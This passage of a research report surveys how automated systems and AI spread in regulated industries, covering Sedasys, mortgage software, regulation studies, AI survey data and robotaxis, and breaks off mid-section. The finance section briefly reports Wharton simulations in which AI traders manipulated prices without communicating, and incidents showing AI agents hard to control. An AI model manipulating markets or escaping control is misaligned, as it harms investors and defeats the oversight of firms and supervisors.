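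Sedasys did better than older sedatives in a randomised trial summarised in *Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia*. A measure combining the depth and duration of drops in blood oxygen was 23.6 with Sedasys and 88.0 with the older drugs. Adverse events affected 5.8% of Sedasys patients and 8.7% of the others. However, the trial didn't compare Sedasys with an anaesthetist giving propofol, which was the service it was supposed to replace.

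Sedasys could do only part of an anaesthetist's job. It provided mild to moderate sedation, but some patients need more, and it couldn't clear a blocked airway. *Robotic Anesthesia* also criticized it for being unable to increase the dose just before a painful part of the procedure. The FDA allowed hospitals to use it only where an anaesthesia professional was immediately available, which reduced the potential savings on staff. American insurers also usually pay anaesthetists separately, so part of any saving would have gone to the insurer while the hospital paid for the machine.

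*Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia* attributes the withdrawal of Sedasys to high costs and poor market acceptance. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* is less certain and lists safety, quality and money as possible reasons. Sedasys already had regulatory approval, but hospitals still didn't buy enough of the machines. This counts against the popular explanation, given in *Robotic Anesthesia* in 2014, that only regulation was keeping automated anaesthesia out of hospitals.

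### Programs that imitated underwriters

The mortgage industry failed to automate underwriting shortly before it succeeded. In the early 1990s, several companies tried to do it by writing down the rules that experienced underwriters followed. Countrywide, a large lender, introduced such a program in 1993 so that each employee could handle more loans.

Its developers found that underwriters relied heavily on intuition, especially when an application was strong in one respect and weak in another. Copying the underwriters more faithfully wouldn't have solved the problem, because so few borrowers default that no underwriter sees enough cases to learn which combinations are dangerous. Foote and colleagues call these programs a dead end. By 1995 people in the industry were questioning the programs' accuracy, and statistical models trained on large numbers of past loans replaced them.

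Regulation can't explain this failure, since the statistical programs succeeded with the same lenders under the same laws. At least one product based on the old method, Desktop Underwriter, survived by changing methods. Its first version mostly applied Fannie Mae's existing manual rules, and Fannie Mae switched it to statistical ones in about 1997. It therefore counts as one success if we count products, but as a failure and a success if we count methods.

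### What separated the fast cases from the others

| Technology | Approval before use | Buyer's main gain | Role left to people | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage software | None comparable to the FDA's | A buyer for the loan | Reviewing doubtful cases | About 60% of eligible loans in six years |
| Mammography CAD | FDA, 1998 | Extra payment | Every diagnosis | 74% of Medicare screening in ten years |
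| Surgical robot | FDA, 2000 | Patients and surgeons | Every movement | 67% of prostate removals in ten years |
| Sedasys | FDA, 2013 | Possible savings on staff | Supervision and emergencies | Withdrawn after three years |
| Imitation of underwriters | None comparable to the FDA's | More loans per employee | Difficult cases | Replaced by statistical models |

In all three fast cases, the organisation that bought the technology also gained from it. Buyers gained less from ADS-B, which mainly helped controllers, and from unsubsidised health records, whose savings went partly to insurers. The surgical robot shows that a buyer could gain without receiving an extra payment.

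The technologies that spread quickly also needed little cooperation or custom design. Unlike positive train control, CAD worked whether or not other organisations had it. One FDA decision covered every copy of a CAD product, whereas digital reactor protection had to be approved plant by plant.

Keeping a person in charge probably helped CAD and the robot, since neither threatened the specialist who used it. Sedasys threatened anaesthetists' work, but mortgage software took over much of what underwriters did and still spread quickly. One difference is that underwriters' managers chose the software, while anaesthetists are licensed professionals with considerable influence over hospital practice.

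Proof of benefit seems to have had little effect on adoption. CAD became routine without making American radiologists more accurate, and Sedasys failed despite a favourable trial. Rapid adoption is therefore poor evidence that a technology works, and a good trial result doesn't guarantee sales.

These five cases suggest causes but can't prove them. They are here because their outcomes were already known and well documented. They also differ in several possible causes at once. A fairer test would take every automated system that regulators approved in a given year, including those since forgotten, and track them for twenty years.

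## Does regulation slow adoption or speed it up?

Individual cases can't show how much regulation mattered, so economists have tried to isolate its effect by comparing large numbers of companies that faced different rules. They find that the effect depends on the rule. Changes to price and payment rules have sped up adoption in some industries, and a privacy requirement probably slowed it in hospitals. Studies of rules that require approval before use have produced conflicting results.

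### What theory predicts

Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, argued that limiting a monopoly's return on capital, as many state commissions do with power companies, leads it to produce inefficiently. Suppose that a regulator allows a return of s on the company's capital, K, and that the company can raise money at a lower rate, r. The most it can earn after paying its investors is

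Profit = (s − r) × K

so it can raise this limit only by owning more capital. A company without the limit would keep replacing labour with equipment until

MPK / MPL = r / w

where w is the wage, and MPK and MPL are the extra output from one more unit of capital or labour. The regulated company behaves as if capital cost less than r, so it goes on buying equipment even when workers would be cheaper.

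This should favour automation, but mainly the expensive kind. Dynamic line rating, which stalled, is cheap. The system American Electric Power studied cost $500,000, while a conventional upgrade cost at least $22 million. If regulators let the company earn 10% on capital that costs it 8%, the system adds $10,000 a year to its profit and the upgrade adds at least $440,000.

*A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (1987), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, lists four studies from the 1970s that found electric utilities using too much capital. Other tests of the theory gave mixed results. A utility can also use too much capital without adopting new technology, by overspending on old designs.

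The opposing argument is that a utility has little reason to cut costs if it can't keep the savings. Suppose a $10 million control system would save $2 million a year in wages. If the state commission immediately cuts the utility's prices by $2 million a year, customers get the whole saving, and the utility gets only its $200,000 margin on the new capital.

In practice, commissions review prices only from time to time. If the next review is three years away, the utility keeps $6 million of savings before its prices fall. *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (Rose and Joskow, 1988) argues that this "regulatory lag" gives investor-owned utilities a strong incentive to buy cost-saving technology. The strength of both incentives therefore depends on how commissions behave, which we can't determine from theory.

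### The hazard rate

Several studies of adoption use the hazard rate, which is the chance that an organisation that has not yet adopted a technology will do so in a given year. If 10 out of 100 hospitals buy a scanner in the first year and 9 of the remaining 90 buy one in the second, the hazard rate is 10% in both years, even though fewer hospitals buy one in the second.

If adoption follows the logistic curve and every organisation eventually adopts, the hazard rate is

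h(t) = b × F(t)

where b is the curve's steepness and F(t) the share that has already adopted. With a 10–90 time of ten years, the hazard rate is about 4% a year when a tenth of organisations have the technology and 22% when half do.

To estimate the effect of a rule, researchers often assume that it multiplies the hazard rate by the same factor every year:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βX)

Here h₀(t) is the rate without the rule, X measures how strongly the rule affects an organisation, and β is the effect to estimate. If X is 1 and β is 0.4, the organisation is about 1.5 times as likely to adopt in any year as one that the rule doesn't affect.

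This method also includes organisations that never adopted. Some earlier researchers studied only how long adopters took, which leaves out organisations that a rule may have deterred altogether.

### Electric utilities and the opportunity to adopt

Rose and Joskow studied 144 American utilities that built power plants between 1950 and 1980. They tracked the adoption of two new boiler designs that used higher steam pressure to get more electricity from the same fuel. The first ran at 2,400 pounds per square inch. Utilities began using it in 1953, and 65% of them had built at least one by 1980. The second, the "supercritical" boiler, ran above 3,206 pounds per square inch. Utilities began using it in 1957, and only 27% had built one by 1980.

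Neither boiler saved enough fuel to justify scrapping a working plant, so a utility could adopt one only when it needed new capacity. Large utilities had that opportunity more often. Rose and Joskow imagine two utilities growing by 10% a year and adding capacity in units of 100 megawatts. The one with 1,000 megawatts builds a new unit the next year, while the one with 100 might not build for ten years. Even if both choose the new boiler at the first opportunity, the larger utility adopts it years earlier.

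An ordinary hazard-rate estimate counts that head start as greater willingness to adopt new technology. When Rose and Joskow instead estimated the chance of adoption only in years when a utility was building, the estimated effect of size on adoption of the first boiler fell by half. Utilities with expensive fuel adopted it earlier, and investor-owned utilities adopted it earlier than municipal and cooperative ones. The ordinary estimates had understated both effects.

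We can learn little about regulation itself from those results. Investor-owned utilities differed from the others in their owners as well as in their regulators, and Rose and Joskow ignored differences between state commissions. Too few utilities adopted supercritical boilers to give a clear result on ownership or fuel costs. Early adopters also gained little from these boilers, which proved unreliable and expensive to maintain, and almost no more utilities adopted them after 1975.

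### Price caps and digital telephone equipment

Telephone companies offer a more direct comparison, because American states regulated them in different ways after the break-up of the Bell monopoly in 1984. Some states kept the traditional limit on a company's return. Others introduced price caps, which let a company charge up to a set price and keep what it saved by cutting costs. Companies were replacing copper cable with optical fibre and older exchanges with digital switches, which route calls by computer.

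*The Effect of Incentive Regulation on Infrastructure Modernization* (Greenstein, McMaster and Spiller, 1995) examined investment in digital equipment by all the large local telephone companies in the US. In a summary of a research grant, Spiller reported that price caps had led companies to install more of this equipment than traditional regulation had. Price caps also worked better than schemes in which companies shared their earnings with customers, although combining the two worked better than a price cap alone. This supports the argument that companies modernise when they can keep the savings.

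However, states didn't choose their rules at random. A state might have granted a price cap in return for a promise to modernise, and the promise would then explain part of the investment. Abel (2000), in *The State Telecommunications Industry Under Price-Cap Regulation*, a review of the research, describes four pitfalls of timing, sequencing, aggregation and classification. Timing is an obvious difficulty with telephone networks, because companies plan them years ahead and may order equipment under an old rule but install it under a new one.

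### Medicare's 1983 payment reform

Until October 1983, Medicare reimbursed hospitals for its share of their spending on labour and equipment. It then began paying a fixed amount for each patient, based on the diagnosis. Many experts expected this to slow the spread of expensive technology.

*Input and Technology Choices in Regulated Industries* (Acemoglu and Finkelstein, 2008) found that Medicare's switch to fixed payments sped up hospitals' adoption of new technology. The fixed payment replaced only the reimbursement of operating costs, which are mostly wages. Medicare continued to reimburse capital costs for another eight years, so a hospital now paid the full wage of an extra nurse but only part of the cost of an extra scanner.

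Acemoglu and Finkelstein compared how hospitals with high and low Medicare shares changed after the 1983 reform, using records from about 6,200 hospitals a year from 1980 to 1986. Medicare patients accounted for 38% of patient days at the average hospital, but the share varied widely, and the reform mattered most where it was high. The reform led the average hospital to add about one facility, such as a CT scanner or an open-heart surgery unit, to the 25 or so it already had, an increase of 4% in three years. Hospitals didn't spend more on capital overall, but they spent less on labour and sent patients home sooner.

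Acemoglu and Finkelstein also estimated hazard rates for ten advanced technologies. Even if no technology responded, ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. After correcting for this, they found faster adoption of three technologies: CT scanners, open-heart surgery and intensive care for newborns.

Of the hospitals without a CT scanner in 1980, 41% had one by 1986, and the reform accounts for about nine of those 41 percentage points. The estimated coefficients imply that the reform raised the yearly chance of getting a scanner by 35% to 42% at a hospital with an average Medicare share. If an increase of that size lasted throughout a technology's diffusion, a rise from 10% to 90% adoption that would have taken 20 years would take 14 or 15.

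The reform also paid hospitals more for some operations, which could have encouraged them to buy the equipment. But hospitals also adopted coronary care units faster, and Medicare paid nothing extra for using those. Intensive care units for newborns increased too, although few newborns are on Medicare. This suggests either that the reform had indirect effects or that something else was changing at the same hospitals. Hospitals with high Medicare shares had fallen behind in 1981, so part of their later gain could have been catching up, but the estimate hardly changed when Acemoglu and Finkelstein adjusted for each hospital's starting level. Their data show whether a hospital had a facility but not how much it used it.

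Payment rules can slow adoption too. *Diffusion of surgical technology. An exploratory study* found that hospitals were more likely to adopt surgical innovations in markets where generous insurers dominated, and that state limits on hospital rates sometimes delayed adoption. But the mix of insurers mattered much less than a hospital's location, size and teaching status. The HITECH payments worked more directly than the 1983 reform, since hospitals could collect them only by using a certified record system.

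### Cash machines and limits on bank branches

Regulation can speed up adoption if the technology offers companies a way around a restriction. Many American states once limited how many branches a bank could open, and "unit banking" states allowed only one office. A cash machine let a bank serve customers elsewhere without opening a full branch, if the law didn't count the machine as a branch.

Hannan and McDowell (1984), in *The Determinants of Technology Adoption*, estimated the hazard rate for cash machine adoption, meaning the chance that a bank without the machines would install them in a given period. Larger banks and those in markets with fewer competitors were more likely to adopt, and state regulation also affected adoption. Rose and Joskow, summarising the study, write that banks seem to have used the machines to get around limits on branches. This motive is inferred from where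 banks installed machines sooner. States with strict limits also tended to have many small banks, so estimating the effect of regulation depends on separating it from the effect of bank size.

*Behind the Diffusion Curve*, another hazard-rate study of cash machines, found that a bank was more likely to install one if a larger share of its local competitors already had. A law that prompts a few banks to install cash machines may therefore speed up adoption by their competitors.

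Laws that require a company to share its equipment can slow adoption, because competitors can use the equipment without paying to build it. Trautman, in *Regulating Communication Technology*, warns that requiring banks to share cash machines can slow their spread. In his statistical model, location strongly influenced which banks installed machines, so a bank that had to share would lose some of the advantage of a good site. He therefore inferred the delay from how banks compete.

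*Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (Grajek and Röller, 2012) followed more than 70 European telephone companies in 20 countries for ten years. It found that rules giving competitors access to a company's network reduced investment, both by individual companies and across the industry. The analysis allowed for the possibility that investment also influenced the rules. However, it measured total investment, which includes spending on more of the same equipment as well as on new technology.

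### Privacy laws and hospital records

Privacy laws could speed up the adoption of electronic records by reassuring patients. They could also slow it down, because they make it harder for hospitals to exchange records, which is one of the main benefits of keeping them electronically. Miller and Tucker (2008), in *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion*, studied 2,910 American hospitals before the HITECH Act. By 2002, about half the states had laws restricting hospitals from disclosing patients' information without their permission.

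In a plain comparison, hospitals in states with privacy laws were slightly more likely to have electronic records. But wealthy or well-educated states might be more likely both to pass privacy laws and to have hospitals that can afford computers, which would hide any harm the laws did to adoption. Miller and Tucker therefore used "instruments", which are factors that predict whether a state has a privacy law but don't otherwise affect whether its hospitals buy computers. Their instruments were sign-ups to the national Do Not Call list and state opposition to a federal law on identity documents.

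Using these instruments, they estimated that privacy laws reduced adoption by 24%. The 2009 version in the journal *Management Science* also gave a reduction of 11% for each three-year period, according to the news site Health Imaging.

The result is fragile because the estimate changes sign between the two methods. The negative estimate in the main comparison was statistically significant only at the 10% level, which is looser than the usual 5%. It also depends on the assumption that hospitals near people who dislike telemarketing don't differ from other hospitals in some other relevant way. Miller and Tucker found little evidence of such differences, but no test can rule them all out.

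Miller and Tucker's evidence on how the laws worked is more persuasive. In states without privacy laws, each hospital that adopted electronic records made a neighbouring hospital about 7% more likely to do so. In states with privacy laws, they detected no such effect, and hospitals gave less weight to whether a new system would be compatible with their neighbours' systems. As a check, they repeated the analysis for intensive-care monitors, whose data hospitals rarely share. The laws had no statistically significant effect on adoption of these monitors, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

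### Approval before use

The closest tests of requiring approval before use come from "certificate of need" laws, under which a hospital or clinic needs a state's permission to buy expensive equipment or start a new service. The state decides whether the area needs the equipment and leaves the question of its safety to the FDA.

*Certificate-of-Need Regulation and the Diffusion of Innovations* (Caudill, Ford and Kaserman, 1995) estimated diffusion curves for haemodialysis, which filters the blood of patients with kidney failure, and found that it spread more slowly where investments required a certificate of need. By contrast, *Diffusion of surgical technology* found that certificate-of-need laws did not delay surgical innovations.

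One possible reason for conflicting results is that certificate laws don't all cover the same equipment. To account for this, Horwitz, Nichols and colleagues (2024), in *Technology Regulation Reconsidered*, asked regulators in every state which laws applied to CT and MRI scanners. They compared about 2.4 million Medicare patients who lived within 50 miles of a border between a state that required a certificate for scanners and one that didn't. People on the two sides of a border should be similar in health and income, so a sudden change in scanning at the border is probably due to the law.

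People on the regulated side were about 2% less likely to have an MRI scan and just as likely to have a CT scan. Scans that seldom help patients, such as those for ordinary back pain, were 20% to 26% less common. High-value MRI scans were unaffected, and high-value CT scans were 6% less common. The true effect on the supply of scanners may be larger, because patients can cross the border for a scan. But the data cover 2009 to 2014, when both technologies were already common, so they are weak evidence of how fast scanners first spread.

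Approval can also affect which products reach the market. Prieger (2002), in *Regulation, Innovation, and the Introduction of New Telecommunications Services*, used a temporary relaxation of federal telephone regulation to estimate that companies would have introduced 62% more services under the lighter rules. He modelled both how often companies created services and how long regulators delayed them. The estimate depends on what that model assumes would have happened otherwise, and it counts services offered rather than customers who used them.

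A regulator's files may also understate the total delay. *Product Innovation, Signaling, and Endogenous Regulatory Delay* (Prieger, 2007) presents a model in which companies that expect a slow approval also wait longer before introducing a product. Data from a few Midwestern states were consistent with the model. If plant owners behave the same way, the NRC's 24-month review at Oconee leaves out any time that other owners spent waiting for someone else to go first.

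### Measured and inferred effects

| Kind of rule | Technology | Estimated effect | How researchers estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price cap | Digital telephone equipment | More installed | Companies under different state rules |
| Payment for equipment but not labour | Hospital facilities | 4% more in three years | Hospitals with high and low Medicare shares |
| Limit on branches | Cash machines | Probably faster | Banks under different state laws |
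| Duty to share a network | European telephone networks | Less investment | Companies in 20 countries |
| Privacy duty | Hospital records | 24% less adoption | State laws, with instruments |
| Permission to buy | Haemodialysis | Slower | States with and without the rule |
| Permission to buy | Scanners | 2% fewer patients with MRI scans, no change in CT | Patients near state borders |
| Stricter federal rules | New telephone services | Fewer introduced | Period of lighter regulation, with a model |

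The Medicare and scanner estimates are the most reliable, because they come from large samples and clear comparisons. The privacy estimate needs stronger assumptions. In most of these studies, researchers measured a difference in adoption and inferred the reason. Acemoglu and Finkelstein, for example, observed that hospitals added facilities and spent less on labour, but they didn't observe managers replacing nurses with scanners.

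None of these studies isolates the effect of safety approval on how fast organisations adopt automated systems. The FDA clears a device for the whole country on the same day, so no group of American hospitals could have bought it without clearance. Researchers could compare countries that approved a device at different times, but those countries would also differ in how they pay hospitals. The studies also leave out professional licensing and malpractice liability.

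## How far has AI spread in regulated industries, and what may it decide?

American banks and hospitals do not need a regulator's approval to let their staff draft letters with a chatbot. Most of the AI in regulated industries has therefore avoided the reviews that delayed digital reactor protection and positive train control. In 2026, about a quarter of American health care businesses and a third of financial ones used AI, but organisations in these industries seldom let it act without a person's approval.

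### The Census Bureau's count of businesses

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks about 200,000 American businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the answers by the consultant Kent Applied, shows that the share of health care and social assistance businesses using AI rose from 18.1% in early November 2025 to 27.6% in early October 2026. Among all businesses with employees, the share rose from 17.3% to 24.6%.

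Those endpoints overstate how fast health care adopted AI. Of the 24 readings the Bureau took before it reworded the question again in October 2026, the first for health care, 18.1%, was the lowest, and the last, 27.6%, was the highest. The second was 21.4%, and the second-to-last was 24.8%. Averages of six surveys are more reliable because the Bureau divides its sample into six panels and takes twelve weeks to survey them all.

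| Average share using AI | November 2025 – January 2026 | July – October 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care and social assistance | 20.7% | 25.0% | 4.3 points |
| All businesses | 17.9% | 23.3% | 5.4 points |

By this measure, AI use started higher in health care than in other businesses and grew more slowly. Health care led by only 0.3 to 0.4 points in the two surveys after the rewording, but two surveys are too few to tell whether the new wording or chance caused the small lead.

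The survey has other weaknesses. Only about 10% of businesses responded between November 2025 and February 2026, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, though that was still some 117,000 businesses. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, puts the standard errors for individual sectors at one to three percentage points, so a change of two points between surveys may be sampling error. "Health care and social assistance" also covers very different businesses, including child care. Nursing and residential care homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

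Finance is well ahead of health care in using AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 33.9% of finance and insurance businesses used AI in the survey that ended on 3 May 2026, compared with 20.2% in health care. About 39% of financial businesses expected to be using it within six months. Yet the financial share had not changed significantly since December, after a year of rapid growth. Allen found that the share of financial firms using AI to produce goods or services more than doubled in the year to September 2025, rising by 9.3 points. The Bureau's question at the time was narrower and covered only that use.

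Both sectors contain thousands of small offices, so these percentages mostly describe insurance agencies and medical practices rather than large banks and hospital chains. In finance, 50% to 60% of very large firms used AI around the end of 2025. Across all industries, an average of 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in the six surveys Willison charted up to October 2026.

### How much of the work AI does

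*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of businesses that used AI did so in only one to three business functions. The most common uses were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Production, distribution and purchasing were among the least common. In a power company or a hospital, production means running the grid or treating patients, the work that regulators watch most closely.

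Few businesses had let AI take over whole tasks. About two-thirds of those using AI said that it only assisted with tasks. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that 10.1% of American businesses using AI had used it to replace a task that an employee did, and 16.1% had used it to replace existing software or equipment.

Finance is ahead in surveys of workers too. Allen reports that 63% of people working in finance used generative AI for their jobs in late 2025, compared with 41% of the whole workforce. Health care workers, however, reported using AI less than people in other occupations in a March 2026 Census Bureau survey of 6,277 employed adults, described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (2026). The gap was widest for generating ideas, followed by administrative work.

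This is consistent with the above-average figure for health care businesses. A medical practice counts as a user if its manager writes advertisements with a chatbot, even if none of its nurses uses one. Large employers such as hospitals and nursing homes also have many staff whose work is mainly physical.

In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used the annual reports that large American companies filed with the financial regulator from 2016 to 2025 to gauge how deeply those companies used AI. They extracted the paragraphs that mentioned AI and had a language model score each company from 1, for no sign of current adoption, to 5, for AI at the core of its strategy and operations. In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5. Another 10% scored 4, meaning they used AI in production and expected financial results from it. In 2022, only 5% scored 4 or 5.

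Most of those companies were in technology, though the paper's figures are inconsistent about how many. It reports that 62% of its 76 technology firms scored 4 or 5, which would be 47 firms, but also that technology firms made up 67% of all companies with those scores, which would be about 70. Depending on which figure is right, between 8% and 14% of the other large companies had reached that level. These include banks, insurers, railways and utilities.

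Companies write annual reports cautiously because misleading investors is illegal. This discourages them from exaggerating their use of AI, but they may also see no reason to mention minor uses, such as sorting a utility's maintenance records. The scores therefore measure AI's importance to a company's business better than they measure whether anyone there uses it.

### Hospitals, doctors and AI note-taking

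Hospitals used AI before they had chatbots, mainly to predict which patients would deteriorate or miss an appointment. The federal health IT office found that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI connected to their record system in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Growth was fastest in billing and scheduling rather than treatment. The share using predictive AI was about 90% among hospitals with the market-leading record system and 50% among the rest. Suppliers can add a model to software that a hospital already has, so the record systems that HITECH subsidised have made it easier to deliver AI.

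The 71% is far above the Census Bureau's figure for health care, but hospitals are a small fraction of health care businesses and much larger than average. The hospital survey also counts older statistical models that a doctor's office filling in the Census questionnaire might not think of as AI.

Individual doctors took up AI quickly. In the American Medical Association's surveys, the share using some form of it rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. Much of that use was paperwork, such as writing discharge instructions or summarising research.

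AI note-taking has probably spread the fastest of these uses. The software, often called an ambient scribe, listens to a consultation and drafts a note, which the doctor edits and signs. Suppliers have generally sold it as administrative software, which needs no FDA clearance. The Permanente Medical Group in California made a scribe available to its doctors in October 2023, and within ten weeks 3,442 of them had used it in 303,266 visits, an average of 88 visits per doctor.

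In a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, researchers assigned 238 doctors to one of two AI scribes or to neither. Doctors who had a scribe used it in only about three visits out of ten. One product reduced the time doctors spent writing notes by roughly a tenth compared with having no scribe, and the other made no clear difference.

### Banks, insurers and fintechs worldwide

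The broadest survey of finance is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). It covers 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions, including 352 financial firms; the rest are AI suppliers and regulators. Of the financial firms, 81% were adopting AI at some level and 40% were at an advanced stage, which the Centre calls "scaling" or "transforming".

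Those averages depend on which firms answered. Fintechs, which are mostly young companies built around software, made up 58% of the financial firms. Of the fintechs, 47% were at an advanced stage, compared with 30% of traditional institutions, such as established banks. The shares that had reached the "transforming" stage were 19% and 6%. The figures for traditional institutions are a better guide to the banks that supervisors worry about most.

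Adoption in this survey also includes pilots. For AI agents, which can carry out a task in several steps and use other software, 52% of financial firms reported active adoption. That figure combines the 29% that were still running pilots with the 23% that had gone further.

Most of the common uses were internal. About 79% of firms were at least piloting AI to automate internal processes, and 75% for software engineering. Customer support, at 74%, was the main exception. Fewer firms used it for work that supervisors examine more closely, such as detecting fraud (57%) and modeling credit risk (54%).

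The regulators were behind the companies they oversee in adopting AI. Only 20% of the 130 authorities that responded were at an advanced stage, and 48% were still exploring AI or not using it. Supervisors can write rules for AI agents without using them, but a supervisor that has never used the technology may find it hard to judge whether a bank's controls work.

### What British financial firms let AI agents do

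Most surveys only measure AI use, but British regulators have also asked what firms allow AI to do. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervise the country's financial firms, published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 86% of them used AI. Only 105 firms completed the full questionnaire, which included the questions about agents. The numbers of firms in the table are calculated from the percentages.

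| What the firm has deployed | Share of firms | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI agent | 80% | 84 |
| Agents that support a person's decision | 80% | 84 |
| Agents that carry out actions within preset rules | 46% | 48 |
| Agents that need a person's approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Agents with broad autonomy | 2% | 2 |

The categories overlap because a firm can have several agents. "Broad autonomy" means an agent can start and complete actions with little human involvement while it acts.

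The 2% figure represents about two of the 105 firms, so the estimate is imprecise. If the firms were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, but broad autonomy would still be rare even at 7%.

The 46% of firms whose agents act within preset rules may matter more. Nobody has to approve each of those agents' actions, so these firms had already delegated some authority, of the same kind a protective relay has. How much a bank has delegated depends on what its rules allow, since this category would include both an agent that may only reset passwords and one that may close accounts.

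The uses firms reported suggest the rules are mostly narrow. The most common agents helped staff with office work or wrote code. Only 16% of firms used agents to communicate with customers automatically, although that would rise to 34% if firms carried out their plans for the next year. No more than 9% used or planned to use agents for any of the most sensitive tasks, such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers.

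Large American firms have drawn a similar line. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which retells a Financial Times report. These firms have used conventional trading algorithms for years, so their caution is about letting AI decide rather than automation in general. One worry is that many AI systems could react to the same signals and trade in the same direction at once. Researchers at Wharton business school also found in simulations that AI traders could end up manipulating prices without communicating with each other.

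The survey's sample probably overstates AI use across British finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that 75% of firms were using AI. But the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a government survey from early 2025 in which only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted it. The government's figure includes many small firms, as well as estate agents. The two regulators also warned against treating the rise from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026 as a consistent trend, because the respondents and the scope of the survey changed.

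The kind of AI in use has changed more clearly. In 2024, foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, accounted for 17% of the uses that firms reported. By 2026, generative AI accounted for 56% of their AI systems. The two categories differ, but not enough to explain the whole increase.

### Why financial firms keep people in charge

One reason for caution is that a firm remains answerable for software it doesn't fully understand. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that British firms considered most important, up from 35% two years earlier. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, 凤凰网 reports.

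Internal checks were also incomplete. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% had a company-wide AI policy, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews of their systems. A firm with a policy but no monitoring would have trouble showing a supervisor what its agents had done, which is a good reason to limit those agents to drafting and advice.

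Firms and regulators also disagree about who should be responsible when AI goes wrong. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators said the regulated institution should bear the main responsibility, but only 18% of financial firms agreed. Firms more often wanted to decide case by case. Until this is resolved, a bank has to assume it will bear the losses if it gives an AI agent more authority.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, says that AI agents have become more sophisticated and that recent incidents have shown how hard they can be to control, individually or in groups. It treats the resulting cyber and operational risks as a growing threat to financial stability. These warnings don't forbid British firms from using autonomous agents, but they make it likely that supervisors will closely question the first firms that do.

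### AI medical devices and autonomous diagnosis

In medicine, unlike in banking, a regulator decides in advance how much authority a diagnostic product may have. The FDA's public list of authorised AI-enabled devices grew from more than 500 entries in 2023 to more than 1,200 by mid-2025. About three-quarters are for radiology, and nearly all assist a doctor who makes the diagnosis, as mammography CAD did.

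Kevin Wu, James Zou and colleagues measured how often doctors used medical AI devices by searching 11 billion American insurance claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for billing codes specific to medical AI. They found 16 such procedures. Only two, one for assessing coronary artery disease and one for detecting diabetic eye disease, had more than 10,000 claims each. Use was concentrated in wealthier areas, in cities and around academic hospitals.

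Claims undercount the use of AI devices. Most products on the FDA's list have no billing code of their own, so a hospital can run one on every chest scan without that use appearing in the claims. The hospital pays for the software itself and hopes to recover the cost by working faster. The 10,000 claims are therefore a poor estimate of total use, but they do show how few AI devices had brought hospitals the kind of direct payment that CAD did.

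IDx-DR, an eye test the FDA authorised in April 2018, is the best example of software that diagnoses alone. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year, and no doctor has to interpret the images.

To get that authority, the manufacturer ran a trial with 900 diabetic patients at ten primary care clinics and compared the software's results with those of an expert reading centre. The software caught 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. The task was also unusually suitable for automation, because the software makes one judgement about one disease, a false alarm leads only to an eye examination, and many diabetic patients had been missing their yearly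 test.

Doctors could bill for the test under its own code from 2021, but it was still uncommon in mid-2023, after five years on the market and with full legal authority to diagnose. Doctors had filed at most tens of thousands of claims for it, in a country with more than 30 million diabetics who need regular eye tests.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began letting software renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The state made an agreement with a start-up called Doctronic under a programme that can temporarily relax state rules for companies testing AI. A patient answers the software's questions about symptoms and side effects, and the software either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor.

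The trial lets the software renew only what a licensed professional has already prescribed. It covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions and excludes controlled substances, painkillers and injections. Doctors also had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software could renew drugs in that class on its own.

The FDA judged IDx-DR on a trial completed before sale, while Utah waived a licensing rule and planned to learn from supervised use. Utah's approach is much quicker, and a state can use it without waiting for federal approval. But the permission applies only within the state, and the state can withdraw it.

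### Robotaxis

Robotaxis have more authority than any of these systems. The car decides when to brake, turn and change lanes with nobody at the wheel. It can request guidance from remote staff in confusing situations, such as a blocked road, but they don't approve its ordinary manoeuvres.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. California was stricter. Companies there needed one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to operate and another from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. In August 2023 the commission allowed Waymo and its rival Cruise to sell driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour.

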